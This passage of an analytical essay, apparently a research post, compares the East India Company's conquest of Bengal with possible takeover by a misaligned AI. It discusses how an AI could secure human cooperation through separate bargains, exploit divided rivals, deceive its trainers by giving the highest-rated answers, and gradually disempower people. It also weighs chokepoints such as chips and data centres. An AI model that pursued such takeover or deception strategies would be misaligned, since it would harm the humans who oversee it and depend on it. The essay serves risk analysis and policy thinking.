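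The evidence for the third step, that the Company advanced through separate bargains, is strong. Most of its important partners did well at first.

| Partner | What he gained | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Mir Jafar | The throne in 1757 | The Company replaced him in 1760, then restored him in 1763 on worse terms |
| The Jagat Seths | The fall of a nawab who threatened their fortune | Mir Qasim killed the two heads of the house in 1763 |
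| Mir Qasim | The throne in 1760 | The Company drove him out of Bengal in 1763 |
| Shah Alam II | A promise of 26 lakh rupees a year, land and protection in 1765 | Hastings stopped the payments and sold the land |
| Reza Khan | Charge of Bengal's government and revenue from 1765 | The Company arrested him in 1772 |
| The sepoys | Regular pay and a pension | Their basic pay stayed at seven rupees while grain prices nearly doubled |

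Each of these people only had to prefer the Company's offer to whatever else he could get at the time, whether or not he approved of the Company ruling Bengal.

The Company's history weakens AI Impacts' point that an AI would struggle to persuade so many workers in so many countries. The Company kept its sepoys by paying them on time, without ever persuading them that it should govern India. Most of the people who keep an AI running would not need persuading either. A power-station operator already has good reasons to keep the grid working, because hospitals and homes depend on it, even if it also powers the AI's data centre. A large, scattered workforce is also hard to organise for a strike. A sepoy regiment that refused orders alone usually lost its place in the army, and the Indian states that fought the Company in 1780 made peace one at a time.

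Specialists such as Reza Khan and the officials who understood the revenue records were much harder to replace than soldiers, and the Company took until about 1790 to remove Indians from the senior posts. But Reza Khan could not use his knowledge to protect himself, because he had Indian rivals who were glad to help the Company against him. The few firms that make the most advanced chips have fewer rivals than he did. If their engineers refused to work, an AI might have nobody else to turn to, so AI Impacts' argument is stronger for the chip industry than for the power grid.

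Offices and contracts also explain less of the Company's success than the third step suggests. They made its power lawful and established whom it could tax, but most of its largest gains followed a military victory. When Mir Qasim tried to use the powers of his office against the Company in 1763 by abolishing the customs duties, the Company went to war. The Company could respond with its army when an official turned against it, but an AI that worked only through contracts and appointments would need some other way to respond if an official cancelled them.

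### How an AI would differ from the Company

The fourth step, from the Company to AI, is the weakest, though some of the differences make the AI case more worrying.

Bengal's rulers and India's states were badly divided, and the Company gained from nearly every quarrel. Today's governments and AI companies are also rivals. But the princes of the 1750s had no earlier example of a trading company taking over a large Indian province, while a government now has that example and can at least recognise the pattern.

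The Company's takeover was also slow. It began collecting the revenue directly fifteen years after Plassey, and took about twenty more to fill the senior posts with British officials. Cotra forecasts that AI will probably become self-sufficient in less time than that, so it would have to bargain with people for a shorter period. But an AI could also act faster than the Company, whose letters to London took five months to arrive.

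The slow pace of the Company's takeover did not protect Bengal much. Mir Qasim saw what the Company's agents were doing to his government and had time to build a new army, but he still lost. A gradual takeover gives people more chances to respond, but the later chances may be worse than the early ones.

The Company's human agents quarrelled, took bribes and often wanted to go home rich. Governor Vansittart reached a compromise with Mir Qasim in 1762, but his own council rejected it. Copies of a single AI might work together more easily.

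In another way, an AI's position is harder. Shulman told Patel that a misaligned system would have to keep giving its human trainers the answers they rated highest, even when they asked it for plans to suppress a robot rebellion. He thinks this makes a takeover far harder than any human revolution or coup. The Company's directors had no comparable test for the men they were supposed to supervise. How reassuring this is depends on whether AI developers can tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest.

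The Company's motives are another difference between the two cases. Historians still disagree about how far anyone planned the conquest, but the Company wanted taxes and cloth, which it could get only from living people. Patel remarked that a conqueror has reason to spare a population that accounts for much of a region's value, but that an AI might not. The Company never stopped needing its subjects, though during the famine of 1769–70 that need did more to protect the total supply of labour and taxes than to protect any particular person. A self-sufficient AI would lack even that reason to keep people alive, so people could lose more to it than Bengal lost to the Company.

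### How often do dependent agents take control?

The Company is a famous example because it succeeded in taking power. Lists of historical precedents for AI takeover tend to consist of successful conquerors, and readers who see only these will naturally think conquest is easy.

Kokotajlo anticipated this complaint. He wrote that many ages have produced a brilliant or lucky conqueror, but that three from the same small region in the same few decades cannot be a coincidence. He added that the conquistadors did not have a long record of failure, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. He also said that he was not a historian and that one set of cases proved nothing about AI. After readers stressed the effect of disease, he added a caveat that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but he withdrew it once he had read three long books on the subject.

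Kokotajlo's defence works better for the Americas than for Asia. The Portuguese captured ports around the Indian Ocean, but they did not take over a large Indian state, and they achieved much less in China and Japan. Kokotajlo counts Albuquerque as a success because ports were what Albuquerque wanted, but he is closer to a failure if the question is whether a small outside group can take control of a whole society.

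In Bengal, the rate at which dependent agents took control depends on what one counts. English, French, Dutch and Ostend merchants all traded there, and only the English took over, which is one in four. That rate could hardly have been higher, because no more than one of them could have ruled Bengal at a time. If one counts attempts instead, the English failed in the 1680s and succeeded from 1757, and the Dutch failed in 1759, so one in three succeeded. The rate per year is much lower, because the English traded in Bengal for more than 120 years before Plassey and made no attempt in most of them.

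Bengal's own officials may be better precedents than foreign merchants such as the Company, at least for an AI that already works inside a government. Murshid Quli Khan began as the emperor's treasurer in Bengal and came to control both halves of its government. Alivardi Khan seized the governorship in 1740 and got the emperor's approval afterwards. Both men needed local soldiers, landholders and bankers, and neither had a safe base overseas. But people in Bengal were used to ambitious officials replacing one another, and a change of governor left much of the old system in place. It is less clear whether people would accept an AI in the same way.

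Chance also mattered. A reviewer of Dalrymple's history of the Company for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the Company's success was far from inevitable and that it would have lost completely if the Indian alliance of 1780 had held together. That is difficult to prove, since Britain might have sent another army. But the Company's success depended on several enemies making peace separately, so the case is a poor basis for estimating how likely a dependent agent is to take control.

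### Reliance on human labour and gradual loss of control

The Company's history also bears on a different worry about AI, that people could lose their influence without any sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need human labour and participation. As AI does more of the work, they would lose that reason to serve people.

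Bengal shows that a ruler's reliance on people's labour can give them little protection. The Company relied on Bengal's cultivators for most of its revenue, but they had no say in how it spent the money. Their labour helped them most when they could take it elsewhere, as some did when landholders competed for tenants after the famine.

Kulveit and colleagues can accept this, since they claim only that reliance on people helps. But the case suggests that the danger they describe could begin before AI replaces human workers, because people in Bengal lost political control while nearly all of them were still working.

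Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios of this kind include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements and fight over it, perhaps before the most advanced AI even exists. The expectation of powerful AI could by itself cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank when customers rush to withdraw their money.

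The Company's history supports him on one point. Its rise looks gradual if one reads only the treaties and revenue accounts, but it met a great deal of opposition, from Mir Qasim's war to the rebellion of 1857. Anyone extending the trend of the 1740s, when the nawab could still stop the Company's trade at will, would not have predicted any of this.

But opposition did not reliably slow the Company. Mir Qasim's resistance led to his defeat at Buxar and then to a settlement that granted the Company all of Bengal's revenue. The rebellion of 1857 ended the Company's rule but left the British with more European troops and a more carefully divided Indian army. The Mughals had resisted more successfully in the 1680s. Jedlička is right that gradual scenarios should include conflict, but they should also include the possibility that those who resist lose and end up with less power than before.

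### What follows for optimists and pessimists

Anyone who argues that a misaligned AI would be restrained by its dependence on people has to say who would refuse to help it. The Company also needed a great many people, and most of them had no practical way to stop it, so an AI's need for tens of millions of workers doesn't show that they could restrain it. The nawabs who did restrain the Company could give an order that harmed it quickly and did less harm to themselves. The closest equivalents today are probably the people who can shut down a data centre or stop the sale of advanced chips.

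Shulman takes a similar view of the supply chain. He told Patel that large server farms are easy to find and attack, which would be a weakness for an AI that revealed its aims early. But he thought the main benefit of such a concentrated industry was that governments could regulate it beforehand. Bengal's history supports acting early, because the emperor could set the terms of the English return in 1690, but by 1763 a nawab could not abolish his own customs duties.

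Dependence restrained the Company for over a century and failed only after the Company had an army nearby and an ally among the nawab's own commanders, so a pessimist cannot treat the case as proof that dependence is worthless. Someone who expects an AI to repeat the Company's success should be able to explain what outside support, like the Company's from Madras and Britain, would let the AI recover from a failed first attempt. They should also be able to explain why people would keep helping the AI after seeing what happened to its earlier partners.

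Cotra's proposal to track how many people AI still needs would help settle some of this, but the total could be misleading. In 1757 millions of people in Bengal produced the wealth the Company wanted, but one army paymaster's decision not to fight mattered more than the work of any of them. It would also help to know how many people could stop an AI by refusing to work, and how quickly it could replace them.
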